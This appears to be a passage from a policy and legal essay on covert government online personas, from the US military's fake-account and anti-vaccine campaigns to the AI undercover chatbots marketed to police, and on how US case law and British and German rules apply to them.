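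Few people engaged with the accounts. The average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. About 22,000 accounts followed the Facebook pages, but the researchers suspected that the operators of the Central Asian pages had bought followers, so the real audience was probably smaller. Two of the Central Asian group's videos got hundreds of thousands of views each, including one about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

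Graphika and the Stanford researchers did not say who was responsible. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin", and Meta named only the United States. Three months later, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". That wording does not specify whether they were soldiers or contractors, or who gave the orders.

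### How Meta applied its rule to its own government

Meta removed the accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which its 2022 report defined as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. The rule covers both state and non-state actors, as Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) had promised, and applies regardless of content. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, classes such behaviour as foreign interference when the operators and the audience are in different countries, which would include a network in the United States that posed as locals in Kazakhstan or Yemen.

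The rule ignores content, so fake accounts can break it even when they post accurate information. Nakashima reported in the Washington Post (*Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*) that Facebook disabled a set of CENTCOM personas in 2020. In Arabic, Farsi and Urdu groups, the personas had used accurate information from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to counter a Chinese story that the coronavirus came from a US Army laboratory.

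Meta enforced the rule against its own government, but gave it a good deal of private warning first. In the summer of 2020 David Agranovich, who later co-wrote Meta's report on surveillance firms, spoke to Christopher Miller, the Pentagon official who oversaw influence policy. He warned that if Facebook could find the accounts, America's adversaries could too. One person told Nakashima that Agranovich's message was "Guys, you got caught. That's a problem." The military replied that many of the accounts served counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up, and some stayed active. In 2021 Agranovich took the complaint to Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser to President Biden. Meta publicly tied the network to the military only in November 2022, more than two years after the first warning. It would probably not have given the Russian and Chinese operators in the same report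 that much notice.

### The Pentagon review

Facebook's complaints in 2021 worried the White House, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, ordered a review of psychological operations. According to Nakashima, a draft concluded that the military needed tighter policy, training and oversight, and closer coordination with the State Department and the CIA. It also found that the military had sometimes spread fictitious information, and attributed this to inadequate supervision of contractors and poor training rather than to a systemic problem. Two officials told her that the Pentagon's leaders did little with the draft until the Graphika and Stanford analysis drew press coverage.

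In September 2022 Kahl told the commands that run psychological operations online to account fully for their activities by October, including whom they were targeting, what tools they were using, why they had chosen those methods and whether the methods worked. The Pentagon's press secretary, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but did not confirm that the accounts belonged to the military (Malay Mail, 2022).

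### The campaign against China's vaccine

In June 2024, a Reuters investigation showed worse conduct than the press had reported in 2022. The military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn people in poorer countries against Chinese vaccines. Reuters interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and contractors. TimesLIVE carried the investigation in full as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

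The campaign began in the spring of 2020 in the Philippines, where China's Sinovac would later be the first vaccine available. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Operators created almost all of them in the summer of 2020, posed as Filipinos, and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". They attacked Chinese masks and test kits as well as the vaccine. CENTCOM ran its own version in Central Asia and the Middle East, using the disputed claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and so broke Islamic law. X's internal investigators traced more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors in Tampa, Florida, where the Ntrepid software would also probably have been based. Reuters does not report any use of AI.

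At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese," one of them later told Reuters. Their opposition might have stopped the plan in earlier years, when the Pentagon needed the embassy's approval for peacetime psychological operations in a country. But in 2019 Defence Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order letting commanders bypass diplomats when acting against China or Russia, and in December of that year section 1631 gave the military wider legal authority for secret persuasion. The people running the campaign did not weigh its effects on public health. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer said.

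Facebook objected to this campaign too. The Pentagon promised in 2020 to stop the Covid propaganda but did not, so Facebook officials arranged a meeting with Biden's National Security Council soon after the inauguration. A senior administration official who learned at the meeting of the posts about pigs described being "shocked". By spring 2021 the council had ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging, but Reuters found some anti-vaccine posts from that April and other deceptive Covid messages that continued into the summer. The Pentagon later told the Philippine government that the campaign ended in August 2021.

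Nobody has measured the harm. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, and Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated in June 2021, but a scare over a dengue vaccine and long-standing distrust of China had already made many people wary.

After the story appeared, the Pentagon told Manila in a document dated 25 June that it had made "some missteps" and had "vastly improved oversight and accountability" since 2022. A Pentagon spokesman was more guarded in public. In Reuters' follow-up, carried by The Star as *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), he acknowledged content about Sinovac's safety but said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters cited.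 He would not say whether contractors were responsible.

### What the Pentagon changed

The senior defence official told Reuters that the Pentagon has rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations. An audit found that GDIT, the main contractor in the vaccine campaign, had not done enough to hide where the accounts came from, and that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. In February 2024 GDIT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

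The methods seem to have changed. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) traced seven news sites to the same lineage as the earlier CENTCOM sites and found that GDIT ran Google ads for all of them. Posts from the sites' X accounts drew more than 67 million views, apparently through paid promotion, and DiResta saw no sign of a network of fake people spreading them. The surviving sites from the earlier generation used to name CENTCOM as their sponsor, but The Intercept (2026) found that they now mention only funding from the US government's budget, in wording that two of the new sites copy. Among the users who challenged the posts, DiResta found only one who correctly identified the US government as the source of the money.

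So the scandal reduced the use of invented accounts without making the sponsor easier to identify. A similar scandal over intelligence collection would have to end differently, because an agency cannot get into a private chat group by buying advertisements. It would have to stop using invented accounts or hide them better.

### The military's defence

Military officials have publicly defended this work. Ryder called psychological operations "an aspect of warfare as old as warfare itself", cited the deceptions of the Second World War, and said adversaries should sometimes receive untruthful information. He added that such operations must comply with US law and Pentagon policy. A senior defence official told Nakashima that giving up clandestine activity online would mean "ceding an entire domain to an adversary". China had in fact used fake accounts to spread the story about the Army laboratory,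 and Islamic State had recruited openly on Twitter.

These arguments are strongest for the CENTCOM personas that passed on accurate health information, although even there State Department officers did not want American policies promoted through false grass-roots support. The wartime comparison fits the vaccine campaign badly, because the campaign deceived civilians in a friendly country who needed the vaccine, while the adversary was a government elsewhere. One officer told Reuters that America had done a poor job of sharing its own vaccines, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

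DiResta and Perrino argue that the United States should not use fake accounts for persuasion, because the benefits were small and the practice gives up the moral high ground. Michael Lumpkin, a former Pentagon official who handled information policy, would allow limited clandestine influence in support of military operations, under "intrusive oversight" by military and civilian leaders. Neither position resolves whether fake accounts should be used to collect intelligence. The officials who spoke to Nakashima named infiltrating a closed terrorist chat group as a valid reason for clandestine methods, and DiResta and Perrino leave open whether undisclosed personas could be justified for that purpose.

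### What carries over to collection

The argument against these programmes that persuaded most people in 2022 was that they did not work. That argument does not apply to intelligence collection, because it relied on likes and retweets, which measure persuasion. A collection persona with four contacts and no posts may be a great success if one of the contacts is the right person, and low engagement would even be an advantage.

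The problems with contractors apply more directly to intelligence collection. A defence official told Nakashima that military leaders lacked the training to oversee "technically complex operations conducted by contractors", and a persona that runs on a vendor's language model is more technically complex than anything GDIT operated. Mistakes would also do more harm. Tracing an influence account embarrasses its sponsor, but tracing a collection account may reveal whom the agency was interested in, through the account's contacts and questions, and may endanger people who confided in it. The audit criticised GDIT for sloppy tradecraft, and better concealment would have answered that complaint while leaving the Filipinos just as deceived.

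Oversight inside the government was slow even when the evidence was public. The diplomats' objections changed nothing, the White House order took months to have its full effect, and the first review went largely unused until outsiders published their findings. Under Section 1631, the defence committees were to receive quarterly briefings, but neither Nakashima nor Reuters reports that a committee raised concerns. Companies did, though inconsistently. Facebook complained for two years, but Twitter had given CENTCOM's accounts special treatment in 2017, and X removed the 300 Philippine accounts only when Reuters asked about them in 2024.

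Platforms would be less likely to catch personas used for intelligence collection. Their investigators found these networks partly through patterns created by broadcasting, such as many accounts posting the same material at the same time. A handful of personas that mostly read and send private messages would not produce those patterns. Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour might not cover them, because it requires an attempt to manipulate public debate. Its rules against false identities would still apply, as would its precedent of acting against surveillance firms.

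Every network described here is known because somebody detected it. These cases therefore cannot show how many collection personas the military runs, how good they are or how often they fail, and the sloppy accounts that were exposed may not be typical of the ones that stayed hidden. The Graphika and Stanford data consist mainly of public posts, so they would not show what an account read or whom it messaged. In the Iranian group, the five Facebook profiles had no visible posts, and some Twitter accounts promoted the views of Iranian hardliners, which does not obviously advance American interests. The silent profiles may only have administered pages, and the hardline posts may have been an attempt to discredit or divide. The published data cannot rule out that either was used to watch hardline circles from inside.

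The reforms also focus on psychological operations. Kahl's audit covered the commands that run them, and the restored role for embassies and the limits on mass messaging apply to them as well. As publicly described, none of these rules would cover an intelligence unit that used the same software and contractor to gather information.

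## AI undercover accounts sold to American police

The Pentagon can classify its persona programmes, but state public records laws let reporters ask American police forces for their contracts, emails and sales material. In April 2025 the technology news site 404 Media, with support from WIRED, used dozens of these requests to report on Overwatch, a product that the New York company Massive Blue sells to police. Overwatch's personas talk to people to collect information about them, and none of the published records describes an attempt to change anyone's opinions.

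### What Massive Blue sells

Overwatch scans social media and other open channels for possible suspects. Its AI personas, which have their own accounts and generated profile pictures, then chat with those people by text message and on social media. These conversations, which JSOC's 2024 request did not include, extend Overwatch's role to elicitation.

The main account, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, draws on a presentation that Massive Blue gave to the Texas Department of Public Safety. The company offers to collect intelligence on suspected drug and human traffickers, but also on "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. It also lists border security and school safety as uses.

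The sample personas are quite detailed. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes Heidi, a lonely, outspoken, 36-year-old divorced activist from San Francisco. Jason is a shy boy who likes anime and comic books, and Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* adds that he is 14, bilingual and the only child of a family from Ecuador. Massive Blue also has a "honeypot" persona, meant to attract targets, who is 25, lives in Dearborn, Michigan, has parents from Yemen and speaks the appropriate dialect of Arabic.

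These personas raise different problems. An adult who tries to meet Jason for sex commits a crime, and the attempt itself alerts the police. Someone who talks politics with Heidi has done nothing illegal. The honeypot persona seems meant for approaching people who share its background, and Dearborn has one of the largest Arab American communities in the country.

### Pinal County and Yuma County

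Pinal County, Arizona, bought Overwatch for $360,000. The commentary site Liberty Nation, drawing on WIRED's account, reports that the state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant for preventing human trafficking. The county was to get round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media, and a "virtual task force of up to 50 AI personas" in three investigative categories. Criminal Legal News puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars. That may be the size of the grant rather than the contract, because the department's *FY2024 Human Trafficking Program* (2024) announced grants of up to $500,000 per agency from the state's anti-trafficking fund.

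If the county used all fifty personas, it paid Massive Blue $7,200 for each, a price that included having AI carry on the conversations. CENTCOM's 2011 contract with Ntrepid works out at about $5,500 per identity, but CENTCOM also had to find up to 50 people to run them.

Pinal County used money for fighting trafficking to buy a product whose maker also markets it for watching activists, though nothing published shows that the county aimed a persona at protesters. Emanuel Maiberg, one of the 404 Media reporters, told Malwarebytes that human trafficking attracts unproven technology because few people know where it happens or who commits it. He said nobody would believe that a chatbot could reduce gun crime.

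By the summer of 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests. Criminal Legal News reports that Pinal County's sheriff acknowledged this after six months of use, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. Yuma County, on the Mexican border, signed a $10,000 contract to try the product in 2023 and did not renew it. Its sheriff's office told 404 Media that Overwatch did not meet its needs. Arrests are an imperfect measure, since investigations can take years and intelligence can be useful without leading to an arrest, but Massive Blue sells the product as a way to catch criminals.

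The company would not say which departments use Overwatch or how many arrests it has helped to make. Its founder said that disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger victims. That is a fair reason to keep a persona's name secret but a weaker one for withholding the number of arrests. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then an elected member of Pinal County's Board of Supervisors, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy replied, "I can't get into great detail because it's essentially trade secrets."

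*Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, a records request by 404 Media co-founder Jason Koebler, gives some idea of how much the law could uncover despite that answer. He asked for privacy assessments, use policies, case reports and training material as well as emails. In August and September 2024 the county released files that its attorney's office described as mostly emails. Koebler appealed because the emails mentioned withholding Massive Blue's first presentations. The county asked him to point to the passage, got no reply, and closed the request at the end of the year. 404 Media got the sales presentation from Texas instead.

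### What has happened since 2025

Since then, no arrests that police credit to Overwatch have become public, and no court seems to have ruled on evidence from it. Interest in the idea has continued, and in August 2026 WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) discussed a company offering AI personas to departments across the country.

The publicly known arrests come from a more limited use of AI, in which a program generates the picture and an officer writes the messages. In September 2026 an officer in Livonia, Michigan, put an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) reports that a man wrote to the account first and asked the boy's age, and the officer answered that he was 15. After they had exchanged messages for days, the man drove from the Chicago area for a meeting, and police arrested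 him. He faces a federal charge of travelling with intent to engage in illicit sexual conduct (CBS News, *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old*).

Other forces use similar methods. In Connecticut, undercover officers use software that makes their faces look younger, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026). Cole also mentions a man who received 12 years in federal prison after investigators used AI-generated images of children to catch him sharing abuse material. As early as 2013, the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes talked to men online through a computer-animated girl called Sweetie.

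Aslan, a newer company than Massive Blue, lets software handle more of the conversation. The start-up, which had ten employees in September 2026, provides AI agents that pose as members of criminal forums and Telegram channels. Axios' *Aslan raises $20.8M for AI undercover agents* (2026) reports that the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and other agencies have worked with it, mostly in short trials. Chase Reid, the chief executive, said that in one case the agents ran autonomously for 21 days. He said two of them joined a Telegram group where six people were coordinating smuggling, and identified the coordinators and the time of the crossing. This account comes from the company itself, but it is far more specific than anything Massive Blue has offered.

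Reid also said that a human oversees all the agents and that he would not allow domestic operations that target or surveil Americans. The company chose this limit itself, and nicknames make it hard to follow on the US-Mexico border.

### Hoffa and the risk of trusting an informer

Without a ruling on AI personas, lawyers have to argue from cases about human informers. The executive order's limits on undisclosed participation apply to intelligence agencies, so a suspect in Pinal County would have to rely mostly on the Constitution and state law.

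The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, offers little protection against undercover accounts. Hoffa v. United States (1966) concerned Edward Partin, a local Teamsters official who spent weeks around the hotel suite of the union's president, Jimmy Hoffa, during Hoffa's trial in Nashville and reported to a federal agent on his attempts to bribe jurors. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that the person he confides in will keep his secret. Hoffa had let Partin in and had chosen to talk in front of him. The Court quoted an earlier dissent in which Justice Brennan called the risk of betrayal by an informer probably "inherent in the conditions of human society".

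Each conversation with an AI persona fits this reasoning, because the target chose to type the message whether the officer was running one account or fifty. A court that applies Hoffa to each chat separately would find no search in any of them.

Brennan's remark is more vulnerable because it describes how society works, which can change. Informers like Partin were rare. He already knew Hoffa and faced criminal charges, and the government paid his wife $300 a month for four months. People could live with the risk of informers partly because governments could not afford many of them. Justice Alito made a similar point about GPS tracking of cars in 2012, writing that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Six years later, in Carpenter v. United States, the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location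 history, partly because the technology gave police a cheap record of movements that they could never have compiled by hand.

Defence lawyers will probably cite Carpenter against AI personas, and I would expect them to lose in most cases.

The Court treated location data differently because a phone reveals it without any deliberate act by its owner, whereas people write chat messages on purpose. The argument for treating chat messages like location data is stronger where a county runs personas in so many groups that it can piece together someone's friendships and opinions.

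### Perkins and questions without a warning

Police who question a suspect in custody must first give the Miranda warnings about the rights to remain silent and to have a lawyer. In Illinois v. Perkins (1990), an undercover agent posing as an escaped convict entered a jail cellblock and asked Lloyd Perkins whether he had ever killed anyone, and Perkins described a murder. The Supreme Court held that the agent did not have to give the warnings, because Miranda protects people from the pressure of a police-dominated setting, and a man who thinks he is talking to a fellow prisoner does not feel that pressure.

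The rule in Perkins easily covers an online persona, since the target is usually at home and can log off. The number of personas matters more when they surround one person. Suppose a lonely man belongs to a chat group of eight, and six of the others are personas that agree with one another and press him to say what he has done. The police dominate that setting almost completely, but under Perkins the setting is judged from the suspect's perspective, and he believes he is among friends. He has a better argument that his statements were involuntary under the due process clause, where courts consider all the circumstances. Brennan, who agreed with the result in Perkins, raised that concern about deception in a separate opinion.

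The Sixth Amendment sets a firmer limit. After prosecutors have charged someone, the government may not deliberately draw out statements about that charge without the person's lawyer, even through an informer. The Supreme Court held in Kuhlmann v. Wilson (1986) that an informer may still listen, but it would be hard to argue that a program designed to keep people talking is only listening. An officer running one informer knows to call him off after an indictment, but a department running fifty personas in hundreds of conversations has to match every nickname against the court's list of defendants. Otherwise, the personas will keep questioning people who have been charged.

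### Laird and the chilling of speech

A protester who is never charged has no trial at which to challenge a persona and would have to sue, which Laird v. Tatum (1972) makes difficult. After the riots of the late 1960s, the US Army collected information on civilian political activity, much of it from news reports and agents who attended public meetings. Activists sued, arguing that the programme discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to hear the claim, because a "subjective 'chill'" is no substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

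Using more personas makes this worse for the people under surveillance, because everyone has more reason to suspect a stranger in the group and any one person can prove less. Massive Blue's presentation could frighten a student activist into silence, but under Laird that fear alone would not give the student standing to sue. Secrecy also makes it harder to sue, because a person who does not know that Heidi was a program cannot tell a court what the program did.

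Groups have a better chance than individuals of being allowed to sue, especially in Arizona. In the 1980s immigration agents secretly recorded services at Arizona churches that were sheltering Central American refugees. The churches learned of the recordings through criminal prosecutions and sued. In Presbyterian Church v. United States (1989), the federal appeals court that covers Arizona let the suit proceed because the churches could show they had been harmed when members withdrew from church activities. A campus group whose members left after learning of a police persona could make the same argument. But the group would first have to find out about the persona, and the churches found out about the recordings only because the government had to reveal its informers to prosecute.

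### Jacobson and entrapment

Entrapment is a defence in criminal law rather than a constitutional right, but it is where courts look most closely at what an undercover agent did. The leading case, Jacobson v. United States (1992), resembles an AI persona campaign carried out by post. In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines of nude boys, which was legal at the time. After Congress changed the law, two government agencies wrote to him for 26 months through five fictitious organisations and an invented pen pal. He eventually ordered illegal material, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was already disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him, and they had not shown that his interest was independent of the government's attention.

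Of the four rulings, this one works best when one officer runs fifty informers. It counts persistence against the police, and a persona that writes every night for months would give a defence lawyer more to work with than occasional letters did. Software could also preserve every message, so a jury could see who first proposed the crime. Criminal Legal News doubts that police would necessarily keep that record intact, and asks whether detectives could leave messages out. The Livonia case would be hard to attack on these grounds, because the man made the first contact and kept writing after he heard the boy's age.

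Jacobson does not restrict whom the police may approach, however, so a county could test thousands of people and charge the few who gave in. Courts would consider each defendant's predisposition separately, and the people who did nothing would have no remedy and would probably not know that the police had tested them. State law can also be less generous to defendants. In Arizona, the defendant has to admit the substantial elements of the offence and prove entrapment by clear and convincing evidence. The entrapment defence does not help people whom a persona questions only for intelligence, because nobody charges them.

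### The FBI's own rules

The Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations, which the Justice Department reissued in 2002 and has since amended, set stricter rules for the FBI than the courts impose. Under the 2002 text, an investigation becomes an undercover operation and needs formal approval when an undercover employee has more than three separate substantive contacts with the people under investigation. A contact is substantive if it includes information of investigative interest. Several messages can count as one contact, depending on factors such as the time between them and changes of subject.

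The head of a field office can approve an ordinary operation for six months and extend it for another six. Headquarters must approve operations that are likely to involve a political or religious organisation, or the news media. The guidelines also deal with the gap that Jacobson leaves. Before offering someone a chance to commit a crime, agents need a reasonable indication that the person is involved in that kind of crime, or must set up the offer so that only people already inclined towards it would respond.

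The FBI's definition of a substantive contact is clearer than the limit DHS sets on masked engagement, but it was written on the assumption that a human makes the contacts. If one agent runs fifty personas and each has two conversations with a smuggling ring, the ring has had a hundred contacts with the agent but only two with any one persona. A hundred is the better count, because the guidelines refer to contacts by an employee, and a persona is not an employee. Reid did not say whether Aslan's 21-day operation was an FBI case, but if it was, it would exceed the threshold on almost any count.

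These rules cover state and local officers while they work under the FBI's direction. That probably includes the Livonia officer, who belonged to an FBI task force. The rules do not cover Pinal County's deputies working on their own. They are also internal policy, so a suspect cannot get evidence thrown out merely because an agent broke them.

### Memphis and "Bob Smith"

A court was able to punish Memphis police for using a fake account to watch activists because of a promise the city had made forty years earlier. In 1976, city officials burned the police department's files on political activists while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was trying to obtain them. The lawsuit that followed ended in a 1978 consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The city agreed not to gather "political intelligence", meaning information about people's beliefs, associations or other use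 of their First Amendment rights, and agreed that officers would not infiltrate groups or pose as members for that purpose.

"Bob Smith" was a Facebook account that a sergeant in the department's homeland security office used to befriend local activists, including people involved in Black Lives Matter protests. This was intelligence collection, because the sergeant could read posts that the activists had limited to their friends, and the office circulated what it learned in regular briefings. He infiltrated the city's protest movement with one fake account and no AI.

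In October 2018 Judge Jon McCalla ruled that Memphis had violated the decree. He ordered the city to train its officers, write rules for searching social media and accept an independent monitor. The decree dates from the era of paper files, but the judge applied it to a Facebook account without much difficulty because it forbids surveillance for a particular purpose, whatever the technique. It would presumably apply to AI personas too, however many the police ran. But McCalla had dismissed the individual activists from the case because they were not parties to the decree, which left the ACLU to enforce it. Few other cities have made such a promise, though New York's police work under court-supervised guidelines that came out of a similar lawsuit.

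In September 2018, about a month before the ruling, Facebook wrote to the Memphis police director after evidence from the case had become public. It said it had disabled the fake accounts it had found and that the department "should cease all activities on Facebook that involve the use of fake accounts". Facebook's rules on authentic identity made no exception for police.

The letter helped the activists where Hoffa and Laird would not have, because Facebook did not need to show a search or a specific harm. But it was one company's decision about its own site, and it came after a lawsuit had already revealed the account. Massive Blue advertises personas that work across many channels, including text messages, where no platform has a real-name rule to enforce. The developer of the underlying language model could also object if its terms limit what police may do with it. Federal law did not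 require the sergeant to get anyone's permission before posing as Bob Smith, whereas in Britain he would probably have needed written authorisation.

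## How Britain and Germany authorise undercover contact online

Britain regulates undercover contact by statute. A British police officer who wanted to befriend activists as "Bob Smith" would first have to consider the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA). In Germany the most important limits come from Federal Constitutional Court rulings on officials who hide their identity online and on undercover officers generally. Both bodies of law are about collecting information and were written with human officers in mind.

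### The British source regime

RIPA calls both informants and undercover officers covert human intelligence sources. A person becomes a source by forming or maintaining "a personal or other relationship" in order to obtain information covertly, or by covertly using such a relationship or passing on what it yields. The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), which public authorities must take into account, gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to minors. If he sells openly, a child whom officials send to buy a bottle is probably not a source. If he sells only to young people he trusts, someone has to befriend him first, and that person should have an authorisation.

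The emphasis on relationships comes from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, including the freedom to form relationships. In the Home Office's view, a public authority that covertly manipulates a relationship may interfere with this right even if it learns nothing private. An AI persona that spent weeks talking to a target about football could therefore need an authorisation.

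An authorising officer inside the organisation grants the authorisation, normally in writing and for twelve months. The officer must believe that using the source is necessary on one of the grounds in the Act, which include national security, crime, public safety and tax collection. Using the source must also be proportionate, and it is not if the organisation could reasonably get the information by less intrusive means. The seriousness of the suspected crime does not make it proportionate by itself.

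A handler directs the source day to day, records what the source reports and looks after the source's welfare, while a controller supervises the handler. The authorising officer has to be a different person from all three. For undercover police, the handler is called a cover officer.

A superintendent can authorise an ordinary informant, but an undercover police officer needs an assistant chief constable's authorisation. The force must then tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the oversight body, within seven days, and a Judicial Commissioner from the same body may comment. Police need no judicial approval unless the officer's total time on the same investigation is going to pass twelve months. A chief constable must then authorise the extension, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it beforehand. Local councils in England and Wales need a magistrate's approval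 from the start, even for a trading standards official to befriend a seller of fake handbags.

Parliament used the Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 to add a power to authorise crimes by covert sources. MI5, the domestic security service, had long let its agents break the law under a policy it kept secret for years, which a tribunal upheld by three votes to two in 2019. Under the new power, the authorising officer must believe that the crime is necessary for national security, for preventing crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. The agency must notify a Judicial Commissioner within seven days, but the source can go ahead immediately. If the commissioner objects, the authorising officer consults a more senior colleague and then decides what to do.

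### What the code requires online

The Home Office treats online contact as a series of steps, and most of the early ones need no source authorisation. An officer may register on a website with false details, because that does not create a relationship, and may build up an invented person's profile by following accounts and liking posts. If the officer asks to join a closed group that a suspect runs, the force will probably need an authorisation for directed surveillance, which covers covert watching likely to yield private information. The force needs a source authorisation once the officer intends to interact with members to obtain information.

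Masked engagement, the DHS category that lets American officers join closed groups under a false identity, would therefore need at least one written authorisation in Britain. The British test also depends on what the officer intends. An officer who stays silent in a group can truthfully say that they planned no conversation, but a force that connects a language model to an account so that it can reply to people already intends conversation. The force should seek the source authorisation before the account joins.

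When several officers share a persona, the authorisation must identify each officer and describe what each will do. Under the code, forces should also consider whether a source is much more technically skilled than the handler or authorising officer, which could weaken oversight. Both provisions concern human operators, but they would also suit an AI persona that runs on a supplier's model and that few officers in the force understand.

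### Who is the source when software talks?

RIPA's definition of a source begins with "a person". The UK government describes sources as informants (also called agents) and undercover officers, all of whom are human. A language model is not a person in English law, so it cannot be a source, even if it does everything a source does.

An agency might conclude that a persona run by software involves no source and so needs no authorisation. Acting on that view would not automatically breach RIPA, because the Act does not make it unlawful to go without an authorisation. But the agency would lose the legal protection of an authorisation, which makes the conduct it covers lawful. A target could sue under the Human Rights Act, arguing that the agency had interfered with their private life without a legal basis.

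It makes more sense to treat the officer who starts the program as the source. The online part of the code applies to anyone acting for a public authority who may interact with people unable to know their true identity, which includes an officer using a chatbot. An officer with two hundred conversations open, most of them unread, hardly "maintains" a relationship with each person in the ordinary sense, but each target believes there is somebody on the other side, and the officer is the only person it could be. An officer who reads the results is also using the relationship to obtain information, which is enough under another part of the definition.

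A supplier's staff who run the personas for the police could be sources too, because RIPA covers members of the public whom an authority asks to form such relationships.

On this reading, the force has to authorise the officer's conduct, including what the program may do on the officer's behalf. The officer would still need a cover officer and a covert operations manager. If the force instead treated the program as the source and the officer as its handler, the chain would have one fewer person, and the handler's duty to look after the source's welfare would be meaningless.

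The code also lets one authorisation cover several sources only if their activities, subjects, intrusion and risks are the same, but it has no equivalent rule for one source with fifty personas. An assistant chief constable would still have to weigh the intrusion on each group of targets, so a single authorisation covering fifty unrelated groups would be hard to defend.

The twelve-month limit is easier to get around. If a force puts a different undercover officer on the same suspect, the Home Office treats it as a new twelve-month authorisation. With human officers, a change of officer usually meant starting a new friendship. An AI persona can pass from one officer to another and keep the same voice and a record of every earlier conversation. The target could then have the same friend for two years while the force counted two one-year deployments, neither of which needed a judge's approval.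 A Judicial Commissioner who noticed would probably object. The Home Office could fix this by counting time per persona rather than per officer.

A program cannot be prosecuted for a crime, but the officer who deployed it might be, for instance if it posted illegal material to keep its place in an extremist group. The 2021 Act can protect people in the agency as well as the source. The agency must make sure the source understands which crimes the authorisation covers. For a program, that would mean testing what it does when someone in the group asks it to go beyond them.

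### Failures with human officers

The regime's record with human officers is poor. The Undercover Policing Inquiry, which the government set up in 2015 under a judge, is examining decades of police infiltration of political groups. Its first interim report, published in June 2023, covers the Special Demonstration Squad, a unit of London's Metropolitan Police, from 1968 to 1982. Officers lived as activists for years, many under the names of dead children, and some had sexual relationships with women who did not know their real identities. The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Mitting, found that only three of the groups were legitimate targets. He concluded that the ends did not justify the means for a police unit, and that the squad would have closed quickly if the public had known its methods.

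Mark Kennedy's case is a better test of RIPA than those operations, which came before the Act and mainly show what happened without a statute. Kennedy, an officer in a national unit, infiltrated environmental groups from 2003 under RIPA authorisations and began a long relationship with an activist, Kate Wilson. In 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, found that the police had violated five of her Convention rights, including freedom from inhuman and degrading treatment. It held that the authorisations were fatally flawed and that the police had not shown the operation to be necessary. It also concluded that senior officers had been extraordinarily naive or unquestioning, or had chosen to look away.

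Kennedy had a cover officer and authorising officers, as RIPA required, but they all worked for the police and benefited from his information. The requirement for a Judicial Commissioner's approval after twelve months dates from 2013, after the scandal broke.

An AI persona cannot have a physical relationship with a target, but it can become someone's closest confidant or online partner. Its supervisors would have every message, so it would be harder for them to claim ignorance than it was for Kennedy's supervisors. But they would also need to read the messages, and a force that bought the software to save labour may not assign anyone to do that.

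### JTRIG and the intelligence agencies

The 2013 rule on long deployments covers police forces and other law enforcement bodies, but not the intelligence agencies. Most of what the public knows about the agencies' online deception comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014 and 2015. They describe the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), a unit of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. JTRIG's main work was influence and disruption, which its training slides summed up as "deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive". It also collected intelligence by talking to people under false identities, which it called online HUMINT (human intelligence).

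The psychologist Mandeep Dhami described this work in a 2011 study for the unit, which The Intercept later published. She listed monitoring the English Defence League, a far-right street movement in Britain, among the unit's tasks. Staff told her that one person could keep up only a few convincing aliases, that an alias lost continuity when a colleague covered for its usual operator, and that the unit lacked speakers of Russian, Arabic and Pashto and pictures for its aliases. Generated faces and language models have since eased all of these problems. The documents are old, and nothing public shows how GCHQ works now.

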